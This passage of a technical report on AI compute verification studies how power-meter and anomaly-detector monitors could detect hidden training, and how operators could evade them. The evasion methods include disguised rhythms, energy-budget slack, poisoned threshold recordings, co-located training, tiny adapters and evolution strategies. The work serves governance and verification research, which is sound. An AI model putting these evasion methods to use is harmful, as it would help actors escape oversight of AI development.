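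The remaining 13% is an average over runs with randomly chosen rhythms, but a real operator would choose the rhythm deliberately. The tracker did worst on runs with about 0.9 to 1.3 cycles a second, detecting only 1% to 7% of windows. If all the escaped runs were in this range, about a third of the runs in it escaped for the full day. For nearly all the escaped runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer with the same test would not have helped.

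An operator could also install batteries or other energy storage that smooths the building's demand. This would not slow training, and data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid. The verifier could place a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

Permitted work can have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model, including inference requests arriving in regular pulses and the cycle of a chip's power controller. Three classifiers that used the tracker's score or the shape of the power curve labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. Bulk evaluation of a model might cause the same problem if many servers start and finish their batches together. An alarm from the building's meter would therefore be a reason to inspect the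 computers, but not proof that any weights changed.

### Would reinforcement learning show the same rhythm?

Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to synchronous training with a rhythm in the range they searched, and they did not simulate reinforcement learning. The timings in the running example suggest that much of a reinforcement learning run would fall outside that range.

If all 256 chips alternate between generation and training, each full cycle takes about 450 seconds, more than a hundred times longer than the slowest cycle the tracker looks for. During generation, each server produces tokens at its own pace and doesn't need to pause in step with the others. During the 123-second training phase, if every server holds its own copy of the training state, the servers need to exchange gradients only before an optimizer step. These exchanges happen once per phase, or every 15 seconds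 if the operator splits the batch into eight optimizer steps, and both rates are too slow for the tracker.

A faster rhythm could appear if the operator spreads one copy of the training state over many servers, because the chips must then exchange data during every small batch. Eight H100s would take about half a second to train on one 8,000-token rollout, so a small batch of two rollouts per server would repeat about once a second, in the middle of the tracker's range. But rollouts differ in length, so the small batches would take different amounts of time unless the software packed the rollouts into equal portions. This variation would resemble the disguise that varies the work between exchanges, but it wouldn't impair learning, because all the small batches would still contribute to the same optimizer step. The tracker worked well despite moderate variation, so it might still find the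 rhythm if the lengths don't differ too much.

The deliberate disguise might also waste less training compute in reinforcement learning. Rewards vary by chance from one rollout to the next, which could make the gradients noisier and raise *B*ₙ, so that large batches waste less compute. For the version that hid 55% of windows, the formula predicts 184% extra compute when *B*ₙ is 8 but only 53% when it is 128.

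A verifier could instead search for the slow alternation between generation and training. Power should change noticeably when hundreds of chips switch together from decode to backward passes. But five minutes of data cover about 300 cycles of an ordinary training run, while the same number of 450-second cycles would take 37 hours to record. Customer demand and cooling also vary over minutes and hours, so more signals would compete with the cycle. The asynchronous layout has no slow cycle, and only its training chips, about 27% of the run's total, could show a rhythm.

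The building-level tracker is therefore much better suited to pre-training than to reinforcement learning. Simulating the three chip layouts would be a cheap test of this conclusion, but the simulation would need a more realistic model of inference power.

### How much work can hide in a power reading

Even if a verifier can't tell what kind of work ran, total energy might limit how much undeclared work was possible. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the same three researchers calculated this limit for an A100, assuming that the verifier trusts the meter and knows the declared work really ran. The remaining problem is that the same number of operations can use very different amounts of energy.

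Part of the difference comes from the data. Multiplying zeros uses less energy than multiplying varied numbers, because fewer transistors switch on and off. On the A100, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. An honest operator's work might use 2.19 picojoules per operation, so the verifier has to accept a total that high. A cheating operator can do the declared work on data that needs only 1.10 and use the remaining energy for hidden work. The chip's power when it isn't computing also varies, which gives the operator more room to hide work.

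The measure *β* is the largest amount of hidden work that the power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. A *β* of 1 means that a whole machine's worth of work could be hidden. It is the smaller of two limits:

*β* = min{ [*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₀) + *q*] / *c* , (1 − *h*)*γ* }

The left-hand limit comes from energy. *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *q* is the uncertainty about idle power divided by the machine's full-speed operation rate, and *c* is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The right-hand limit comes from time, since hidden work can use only the capacity that declared work leaves free. *γ* is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. Increasing *h* raises the energy limit and lowers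 the time limit.

The value 1.16 is the worst case when the verifier has only the meter and a check on the declared number format. The hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the A100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones (*γ* = 2), at 0.51 picojoules per operation. Uncertainty about idle power, 41 watts, adds 0.13 picojoules. The two limits meet when declared work fills 42% of the machine:

(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 0.58 × 2 ≈ 1.16

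The result can exceed 1 because *β* counts capacity in the declared format, and hidden 8-bit work runs faster than work in that format. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the operator reaches every favourable extreme at once, and the hidden operations that used 0.51 picojoules each only multiplied zeros, which does no useful work. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case would be 0.66.

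The value 0.41 comes from a demonstration on a real chip. The researchers ran declared work on data that takes a lot of energy to process and recorded the energy used. They then ran the same number of operations on data that takes less energy and added hidden 8-bit work until the total energy was about the same. With declared work at about 22% of capacity, they could add hidden work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without exceeding the verifier's alarm limit. The worst case for a meter with a format check therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. An operator serving real customers might be able to hide less work, because the customers' requests and the declared model largely determine the data.

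Getting down to 0.059 takes several further assumptions:

- **The verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips.** This replaces the wide range of possible energy costs with a measured value. The calculation allows an error of 0.05 picojoules per operation for differences between the two sets of hardware, and lowers *β* to 0.34. The verifier must also know the clock speed of the operator's chip, because the voltage usually changes with it. No suitable method is ready for use, and without one *β* stays at about 1.
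- **The hidden work resembles a real language model.** The researchers measured two versions of a layer from a language model with 8-bit weights, and the cheaper one used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If all hidden work costs at least that much, *β* falls to 0.071.
- **The chip is never cold.** A chip that has been working draws more idle power than one that has just been switched on. Excluding the cold state reduces the uncertainty to 31 watts and *β* to 0.059.

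The second assumption makes the largest relative difference and may be the hardest to justify, because an operator could look for useful work that costs less. All the measurements come from one model of chip and its built-in energy counter. An outside meter would also pick up the power used by cooling and voltage conversion, which is uncertain.

Even a *β* of 0.059 leaves enough room for the reinforcement learning run in the example, because the verifier has to tolerate about 47 watts of unexplained power per chip. The researchers have not extended the bound to many chips, but if the allowance added up across 10,000 A100s, it would be about 470 kilowatts. A hidden run on 256 of those chips, each drawing its full 400 watts, would use about 100 kilowatts. A trusted measurement of idle power would lower *β* to 0.030, but the allowance would still be more than twice what the run needs.

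## Checking chips against recordings of declared work

The classifiers described so far learn what training looks like, so disguised training can evade them if it resembles none of their examples. A verifier could instead learn what the declared work looks like and raise an alarm whenever a chip does anything else. Hidden training would then have to imitate a particular permitted job, which is harder than looking unlike known training.

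Scher and Thiergart proposed asking whether chips are doing the declared work instead of whether they are training, because a classifier built in one country may work badly on another country's models, software and chips. Inspectors would read the code once while recording power draw or other measurements from the operator's own chips. They would ask to see the code again only if later measurements differed from the recording. A declared job could be as specific as serving Llama 3 70B in 8-bit numbers on 128 H100s.

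They expect the readings to depend very little on what the text is about. A model should produce much the same readings when it answers questions about sport as when it answers questions about cybersecurity, so inspectors could record harmless requests without ever seeing the secret ones.

This is good for secrecy, but the recordings, like a profiler's counts, probably could not distinguish the declared model from a secretly improved version of it, because both perform the same operations. The verifier would still need recomputation to catch rollouts from the improved version.

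### A detector that never sees training

Kimpson tested this approach on one H200 and found no earlier test of it with sensors outside the chip. A Rogowski coil recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The chip ran a language model with 168 million weights, which is far smaller than the models a state would serve. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

Other runs contained ordinary training, non-AI work, and training disguised in five ways. In time-sharing, training and inference alternated in time slots. In co-location, they ran as two separate programs, and the chip's driver switched rapidly between them. The remaining disguises disturbed the timing of the training steps or lowered the chip's power limit.

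Kimpson's software turns each five-second window into 25 numbers that describe the pattern of the fluctuations but not their size. An isolation forest then measures how unusual the window is. Each of its 500 trees repeatedly picks one of the 25 numbers at random and splits the windows at a random value. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits. The score is

*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window, and *c* is the number needed for a typical point in random data, about 10.2 with the software's default settings. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes six scores 0.67.

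Kimpson trained the forest on 680 windows, or about 57 minutes, of declared work, of which half was decode, a quarter prefill and a quarter idling. To set the alarm threshold, Kimpson scored another 28 minutes of decode and idling from a different day and chose 0.629, the score that 5% of those windows exceeded.

For continuous monitoring, the software scores a new five-second window every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and ends after five in a row stay below it. This rule removes isolated errors, but the windows overlap, so even a momentary disturbance falls within five of them, and a harmless one could set off an alarm if it pushes at least three over the threshold.

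### Results on one chip

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, whether or not the training was disguised. Kimpson then monitored a day of recordings with 192 episodes of time-shared training hidden in declared inference, each lasting 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught 188 of them, and the recording cut the other four short.

In 47 of those episodes, an alarm was already on at the start, probably left over from the previous episode. In the others, the median delay before the alarm was 3.0 seconds. To raise it that quickly, the detector must have flagged windows in which training filled only the last one to three seconds.

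The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Decode ran for only 29 minutes and produced no false alarms, so the true rate during decode could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, at 95% confidence. To show that decode causes less than one false alarm a day on a chip, a verifier would need about three days of decode without any. The test day included no prefill.

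The margin between permitted and forbidden work was also thin. Declared windows scored 0.39 to 0.68, while co-located training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored 0.66 to 0.71. In the run that was hardest to detect, training and inference ran side by side without either pausing, and the lowest score was 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, so at its highest it was only 0.017 below that run's lowest score.

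Whether a classifier learned from the monitored chip seems to matter more than whether it saw examples of training. One that Kimpson trained on labelled recordings from this H200 also caught all the co-located training, though it raised three false alarms during the 29 minutes of decode. By contrast, the version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier that had learned their disguises labelled every window of Kimpson's declared prefill as training.

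### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on the recordings of declared work. Kimpson calls a failure loud if it causes alarms on declared work, which show the verifier that something is wrong, and silent if it lets training through without such alarms. The table shows what happened when the recordings were incomplete or contained training. The forest learned from the "learning recordings", and the "threshold recordings" were used to set the threshold.

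| Problem with the recordings | Effect on hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All co-located windows and all 188 episodes detected | One in 8.8 hours | None |
| Prefill and idling missing from both sets | All co-located windows detected, but the alarm was already on at the start of 164 of 188 episodes | On for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Prefill and idling missing from the learning recordings, idling still in the threshold recordings | All co-located windows and all 188 episodes missed | None | Silent |
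| 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings | Hardest co-located run missed completely | None | Silent |
| About four minutes of training in the learning recordings | A separate full fine-tuning run missed completely | None | Silent |

In the first silent case, the forest had learned only decode, so it gave idling very high scores. Half of the threshold recordings were idling, which raised the threshold to 0.786. Almost no training scored that high.

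An operator could cause the second kind of silent failure on purpose. The top 5% of the 340 threshold windows is 17 windows. If the operator trains during 18 extra windows, their scores fill the top 5%, and the threshold rises to about the lowest of them. A stricter threshold makes this easier. When Kimpson allowed only 1% of declared windows to exceed the threshold, four windows of training, or 20 seconds, were enough to hide the hardest run. At 10%, hiding that run took 38 windows.

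The verifier might not notice the change in the threshold. All the training scored below about 0.71, so raising the threshold by at most about 0.08 would hide it, and resampling alone moved the threshold by almost 0.1.

Training in the learning recordings can hide later training, because the forest comes to treat it as normal. The effect depends on the kind of training. Four minutes of training in the recordings hid full fine-tuning but left a LoRA run fully detectable, and the hardest co-located run went undetected only when training made up 60% of the recordings.

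### Witnessed recordings and known training runs

Inspectors can guard against both kinds of tampering by witnessing the recordings, provided they can be sure that the code they read is the code that runs, which Scher and Thiergart acknowledge could be difficult. The inspectors could choose the prompts themselves and re-run some of them on trusted chips. This would confirm that the declared inference took place, but a second program might still have used the chip's spare time. Keeping the chip fully loaded would leave less spare time, but the verifier would then have no recording of the chip under a light load, so light loads could cause false alarms later.

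Kimpson compares the problem to warhead verification, where inspectors check warheads against a template and the hard part is proving the template is genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding this difficulty by having the verifier record permitted work on its own hardware, which the operator cannot corrupt. Recordings from the verifier's hardware would then also have to match the operator's chips.

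Recordings of declared work don't always match the same chip on another day. Kimpson built small sets of recordings, each from four minutes of decode. On average, these sets flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The full set, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows over five days. Inspectors would therefore have to witness several sessions, which may be a lot to ask, and nobody has tested whether the recordings remain valid for months.

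The verifier can also run training that it knows about and check that the alarm goes off. This easily exposes some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. The monitor that had learned only decode and used the raised threshold flagged just 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single known run would reveal the fault. But after 18 training windows had raised the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training while missing the hardest co-located run, so a known run of ordinary training would wrongly suggest that the monitor worked.

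The known run therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training does. To choose it, the verifier again has to guess how the operator might disguise training, even though the detector does not learn from examples of disguised training. For reinforcement learning, a good choice would be a short LoRA run on recorded rollouts, mixed with increasing amounts of real inference until the alarm stops going off. The agreement would have to let inspectors run this training on the monitored chips.

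### Reinforcement learning on the same chips

None of the recordings contained reinforcement learning. The time-shared episodes are the closest comparison for an operator who alternates between rollouts and updates on the same chips. *Jet-RL* (2026), which proposes using the same 8-bit number format for training and rollouts, divides each reinforcement learning step into decode, prefill and training. An inspector who had recorded a permitted service would already have examples of decode and prefill.

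Even the idle time in a rollout phase can look like permitted inference. *History Rhymes* (2025), which speeds up rollouts by reusing earlier ones, found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the phase. If rollouts match the recordings of declared decode, only the weight update should stand out.

Rollouts might not match the recordings, however. They run on the same inference software as ordinary services, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, but usually in large, full batches. If inspectors recorded only a lightly loaded chat service, the rollouts themselves might trigger alarms. The operator could avoid the alarms by declaring a bulk service, such as writing synthetic data, and having inspectors record that too.

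In the running example, the chips generate for 328 seconds and then train for 123, and Kimpson's monitor caught episodes of a similar length. Other runs would also have long training phases. According to *SortedRL*, generating one batch of rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. In *RollPacker* (2025), a study of avoiding waits for the longest answers, training took 21% to 23% of each step and generation about 70%. At those proportions, 15 minutes of rollouts would be followed by nearly five minutes of training. Even if training took only 5% of the step, it would last about 47 seconds.

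However, Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained a complete optimizer step, and most windows in these long training phases would not contain one. The detector might still flag these windows as unlike prefill, but the published detection rate doesn't cover this case. If it missed them, the monitor would have to detect a single step of about 33 milliseconds in the five windows that contain it.

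An operator could also spread the update evenly through the cycle by running it beside the rollouts, as *CTRL* (2026) does to speed up reinforcement learning. Updates take about 27% of chip time in the running example, just above the 25% that was the lowest share in Kimpson's co-located runs. The detector caught every window of those runs. But an operator who wanted efficiency would have no reason to pause either program, so the system would most resemble the run that came closest to escaping detection.

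There is no evidence from co-located runs below 25%, although an operator could go well below that by discarding rollouts or serving customers on the same chips. The study also left out diluted LoRA, the disguise that worked best against both earlier classifiers.

The study also didn't test operators who adapt to the detector. A state with a copy of the recordings and the forest could adjust its training software until the scores fell below 0.629. It would have to match the declared work closely enough on all 25 numbers. That may be much harder than fooling a training classifier, but the margin is too thin to give much reassurance.

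If the updates happen on other chips, the detector may have nothing to find. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that generates rollouts on chips used to serve customers. Those chips would do only declared kinds of work, apart from receiving new weights.

### A service with many models

The state in the example might serve ten models to hospitals, ministries and customers, at four levels of demand and with three typical prompt lengths. Recording each of the 120 combinations for 14 minutes, the length of Kimpson's shorter runs, would take about 28 hours of chip time per session. This is practical, and the work could be divided among identical chips if their readings matched closely enough.

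Accuracy may be a bigger problem than recording time. One forest accepted decode, prefill and idling together, so the verifier doesn't need a separate detector for each kind of work. But every new job widens the range of readings that the forest classifies as normal, and readings from some training could fall within that range. Kimpson did not test how the detector performs as the list of declared work grows.

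Real services also interrupt decode with short bursts of prefill for new requests, and recordings of each phase alone may not cover this mixture. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings entirely, the detector flagged all of it, and it might also flag an unrecorded mixture.

New models and software updates would keep creating gaps in the recordings. Suppose the ministry of health switches to a new model before inspectors have recorded it, and the alarm stays on all day. If the inspectors then record the model and use the recording only to raise the threshold, they could stop the false alarms but miss actual training. They also have to add it to the learning recordings and repeat their tests with known training.

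The operator decides what to declare, so it also has some control over how hard the problem is. A long list of unusual jobs would give it more ways to disguise training as declared work. The agreement could limit this by allowing only a short list of models and software versions and requiring a new recording before any change. These rules would suit a stable public service better than a company that updates its software every week.

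### What an alarm would prove

An alarm means the chip probably did something unlike the recorded work, but that wasn't necessarily training. In Kimpson's tests, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, because hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work had nearly the same range of scores.

It also can't show that a model has improved. Kimpson included training runs that discarded every update, and the detector flagged every window of them. An operator accused of training could say that the chips had been running a hardware test or a failed experiment, and the current readings could not disprove this.

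If the agreement requires the operator to declare every job, any undeclared work breaks it, whatever the purpose. But if it forbids only weight updates, the alarm is a reason to investigate. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must look into even though it may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan.

Inspectors would need evidence from the time of the alarm, because by the next day the operator might have deleted the training program and moved the new weights elsewhere. If the alarm immediately triggered a protected copy of the chip's memory, or a fingerprint of the weights it held, they could compare that with the declared model.

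## Updates that are rare, small or made without gradients

Rahman and Tajdari disguised training by mixing weight updates with 2 to 20 times as much inference. Reinforcement learning on shared chips produces a similar mix even when the operator has nothing to hide, because generation is slow. The chips might generate rollouts for nine minutes and then compute an update for one. Some researchers train models by adjusting only a few numbers, and others train them without computing gradients. Either method could leave a detector with even less to find.

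### An update every ten minutes

Suppose a group of chips spends 60 seconds of every 600 computing an update. These numbers are illustrative but plausible for a run with long answers. In the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 87% of each step, so updates took at most 13%.

The verifier takes a five-second reading at a random moment. It touches the update if it starts during those 60 seconds or up to five seconds before them, so the chance is 65/600, or about 11%. With *n* independent readings, the chance of touching at least one update is

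1 − (1 − 65/600)ⁿ

The chance that at least one reading catches an update passes 95% at 27 readings, but only if the readings are spread out over time. Twenty-seven consecutive readings cover only 135 seconds and would overlap an update about a third of the time. Reading 27 chips of the same job at the same moment doesn't help either if all of them update together.

The detector may also miss an update that a window touches. If it flags only half of the windows that touch one, the verifier needs 54 readings. Every training recording by Gargiulo and Kulp contained a complete optimizer step. If the detector needs a complete step in the window, and each cycle has only one, the verifier needs about 360 readings.

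Continuous monitoring removes the sampling problem because it covers all 144 updates in a day, but it also gives the detector many more chances to make errors.

### Counting the false alarms

A day contains 17,280 five-second windows. At an assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window, a chip doing only permitted work produces about 17 false alarms a day, and 10,000 such chips produce about 170,000. Taking 27 random readings per chip instead would produce about 270 false alarms across all the chips. The 0.1% rate is optimistic, since Rahman and Tajdari measured a rate about 30 times as high.

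As with the telemetry classifier, the verifier can count alarms over a day and investigate only the chips with unusually high counts. If errors are independent, a chip that averages 17 false alarms a day will reach 39 on about one day in 200,000. Across 10,000 chips, a threshold of 39 would therefore cause one needless investigation about every three weeks.

This rule would work even with a poor detector. In the example, 1,728 windows a day fall within updates. A detector that flagged 3% of those windows and 0.1% of the rest would raise about 67 alarms a day on a training chip, above the threshold of 39. Combining counts from all the chips in a job would strengthen the evidence, provided the verifier knows which chips those are.

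Unfortunately, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the errors in *n* windows have an average correlation of *ρ*, the windows carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at only 0.01, a day's 17,280 windows are worth about 99. The standard deviation of the daily count rises from about 4 alarms to 55, so a chip that does only permitted work could easily reach 39.

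Correlated errors can have ordinary causes. A hospital might summarise a large batch of documents every night, and the detector might mistake this work for training in hundreds of windows. If thousands of chips ran the same service, the detector would make the same mistake on all of them, so averaging over the chips wouldn't remove it.

More windows from the same sensor therefore help less than the simple calculation suggests. A different kind of evidence, such as network traffic or a fingerprint of the weights, would help the verifier more, because a batch of summaries that a power classifier misclassifies shouldn't change the weights.

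### How few numbers can teach a model

In ordinary LoRA, the number of trained parameters depends on the model's width. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) tested LoRA down to rank 1, where the matrix *B* has a single column and *A* a single row. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA could still match full fine-tuning at that rank. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, rank 1 means about 3 million trained parameters, and Schulman's study did not go lower.

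Morris and colleagues went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA. It first breaks each weight matrix *W* into its strongest directions, *U*, *Σ* and *V*, and keeps these fixed. The adapted matrix is then

*W*′ = *W* + *UΣ*(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

where the *P* matrices are small, random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, and many layers can share the same ones. At the extreme, a single number controls the whole adapter.

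Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with only 13 trained numbers (26 bytes). The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so training added either 15 points or about 3.

Harder maths is more informative. The table shows average scores over six tests, with the number of trained parameters in brackets. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier paper, so small differences may not be meaningful.

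| Model | Untrained | A few hundred parameters | Twice as many | Over 100,000 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 45.0% (252) | 46.1% (504) | 46.9% (129,024) | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% (196) | 54.4% (392) | 54.6% (100,352) | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% (196) | 52.8% (392) | 55.0% (100,352) | 59.5% |

Training 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87% of the improvement from full training, but gave Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which had more to gain, only 29%. Even training 100,352 parameters left the Math model 4.5 points behind full training.

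Morris and colleagues attribute this to how little information reinforcement learning supplies. A right-or-wrong score on a rollout carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, so the rewards held at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Supervised training on worked solutions also pushes a model to learn details of wording that don't matter to the answer. It did much worse than reinforcement learning with tiny adapters, reaching 84% on GSM8K with 120 parameters, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning.

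The models may also have already been able to do most of this. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, and suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues more broadly that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model can already do. In one test, LoRA adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as their base models learned from only 100 problems to imitate models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They matched those models' accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500 for all four pairs of models.

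That test shows how compactly an adapter can store the result, but someone had to train the original model first. All these results also come from maths problems whose answers a program can check. Tasks that require new knowledge or long sequences of actions might need much larger updates.

### Few changed weights, nearly as much computation

A tiny adapter almost eliminates the optimizer step. The gradients and Adam's running averages for 13 parameters take up less than 200 bytes. But computing those gradients still requires a backward pass, as in any LoRA update. At LoRA's 4*N* operations per token, the update in the running example still takes about 6 chip-hours, down from about 9.

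So a verifier who looks for backward passes has about a third less arithmetic to detect, and one who looks for the power dip of the optimizer step may have almost nothing to detect. Detection rates for diluted LoRA were poor in the telemetry and power studies, and still smaller adapters, which neither study tested, may be even harder to detect.

Full fine-tuning can also leave most weights almost unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only small subnetworks of a language model. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied the Mukherjee team's measure to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and found that about 95% of the weights had changed by less than one millionth. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang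 and Pan (2026) found that about 88% of the weights in a 4-billion-parameter model had changed by no more than ten millionths, which leaves nearly 500 million weights that changed by more.

Rounding may account for some of this, since a weight of 0.01 stored in bfloat16 can move only in steps of about 0.00006.

Changing only a few weights doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because the backward pass still computes a gradient for every weight, and which weights changed is known only once training ends. Inspection can also still detect the change. A fingerprint that covers all the weights changes if any one of them does. Even a verifier who compared only 100 randomly chosen weights with the declared model would miss a change to 5% of the weights only 0.6% of the time, if the changed weights were spread evenly. A separate adapter would still need its own check.

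### Training without a backward pass

Evolution strategies are an older family of methods that improve a model by trial and error on its weights. Slightly different versions of the model write answers, and the update favours the versions that do better. GRPO instead compares several answers from a single model and updates it to favour the better answers.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to whole language models with up to 8 billion weights. Each iteration has three steps:

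1. **Perturb.** The software makes 30 copies of the model, one after another or in parallel, and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy.
2. **Score.** Each copy answers the training questions, and a program scores the answers.
3. **Combine.** The software adds the 30 sets of noise to the original weights in proportion to their scores, moving towards the copies that scored above average and away from the others.

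In symbols, if copy *i* uses weights *θ* + *σεᵢ*, where *εᵢ* is random noise and *σ* sets its size, the update is

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · (1/*N*) Σ *Zᵢεᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of copies, *α* is the step size, and *Zᵢ* is copy *i*'s score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

This works because the software can estimate the gradient from the scores, using only forward passes. For small noise, a copy's score is about *f*(*θ*) + *σ*(*g* · *ε*), where *f*(*θ*) is the original model's score and *g* is the gradient. Multiplying each score by that copy's *ε* and averaging over many copies cancels the first term and leaves *σg*.

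The estimate is extremely noisy. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) gives the estimate's expected squared error as about *d*/*N* times the squared length of the gradient, where *d* is the number of weights and *N* is the number of copies. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 30 copies, *d*/*N* is about 560,000. It seems surprising that a model could learn anything from such updates.

Hoy and colleagues explain that most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, so random movement along them does little harm, while the small useful part of each update adds up. They predict that random movement alone should move the weights a distance of √(*α*²*dT*/*N*) after *T* iterations. With their settings and 4 billion weights, this gives about 87, 122, 150 and 173 after 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations. The measured distances were 87.3, 122.8, 150.0 and 173.0, so almost all of the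 movement was random. GRPO moved the weights only 1.0 to 1.8 on the same tasks.

Instead of storing the noise, Qiu and colleagues kept only the random seeds, short numbers from which a computer can regenerate exactly the same noise. They added the noise to the model layer by layer, scored the model, and then subtracted the noise, so training needed little more memory than inference.

Giving every copy its own full set of weights is still slow, because the chip can't share one reading of the weights among many answers. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this with a method called EGGROLL, which uses thin matrices much like those in LoRA. With noise of rank 1, a layer computes

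(*W* + *σabᵀ*)*x* = *Wx* + *σa*(*bᵀx*)

for an input *x*. All the copies share the expensive multiplication *Wx*, and *bᵀx* is a single number for each copy. Sarkar and colleagues reached up to 91% of the speed of pure inference, over a hundred times the speed of ordinary evolution strategies on large models. The combined update isn't restricted to rank 1, because it adds up the noise from thousands of copies.

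### How the results compare with gradient methods

Several of these studies used Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows the accuracy of each method after training. Where a study tested more than one GRPO or evolution setting, the table shows the best result.

| Study | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 37.3% | 14.8% |
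| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B | 35% | 23% |

Qiu and colleagues reported a large advantage for evolution strategies over GRPO on all seven models they tested. With the same number of scored training examples, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points, and the better GRPO setting raised it by 21.4. But Abdi and colleagues got far better results from GRPO on two of the same models. On the Llama model, their result for evolution strategies was close to Qiu's, which suggests that much of the reported advantage came from weak GRPO runs. Abdi and colleagues say that differences in the two studies' settings or evaluation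 methods might also explain the discrepancy.

Abdi and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies on four tasks and two models, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the gap as 3 to 4 points, which is accurate for most of the comparisons, but it was more than 22 points for Llama on Countdown. On a newer model, Hoy and colleagues found that 300 iterations of evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Neither method is clearly better, but evolution strategies seem able to teach small and medium-sized models about as much as GRPO on short tasks.

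EGGROLL and GRPO also seem to need similar amounts of compute, at least at this scale. In the RWKV comparison, Sarkar and colleagues gave both methods the same hardware and time. EGGROLL could fit 1,024 answers at once on a single chip, and GRPO could fit 64. Using RWKV helped because it doesn't store keys and values for earlier tokens, which leaves more memory for copies. On Qwen models, which do store them, the two methods performed about equally well.

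In a larger run, Sarkar and colleagues trained an RWKV model with 14 billion weights on 32 chips for 12 hours. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. They could not run GRPO for comparison because Adam's extra state did not fit in memory.

Kaya and Hashemi then made the method more efficient. The usual EGGROLL software tests each set of noise twice, once added and once subtracted. Their version tests it once and compares its score with the average score of the other copies. In about 29 hours on two H100s, this allowed 523 updates instead of 200 for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.7% to 52.8%. The comparison was with the earlier version of EGGROLL, so it doesn't show how GRPO would have done. For a verifier, the score may matter less than the small scale of the run,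 which used a tiny part of what 10,000 registered chips can do.

Evolution strategies can weaken a model's earlier abilities. When Hoy and colleagues used them to train one model on four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. With GRPO, it rose slightly to 78.3%. Abdi and colleagues saw a drop of about 10% on a test of earlier abilities as training continued, even after the model had stopped improving on the new task. The method is also sensitive to the size of the noise. Kaya and Hashemi found that quadrupling it reduced average reward by 70% to 100% on two small models.

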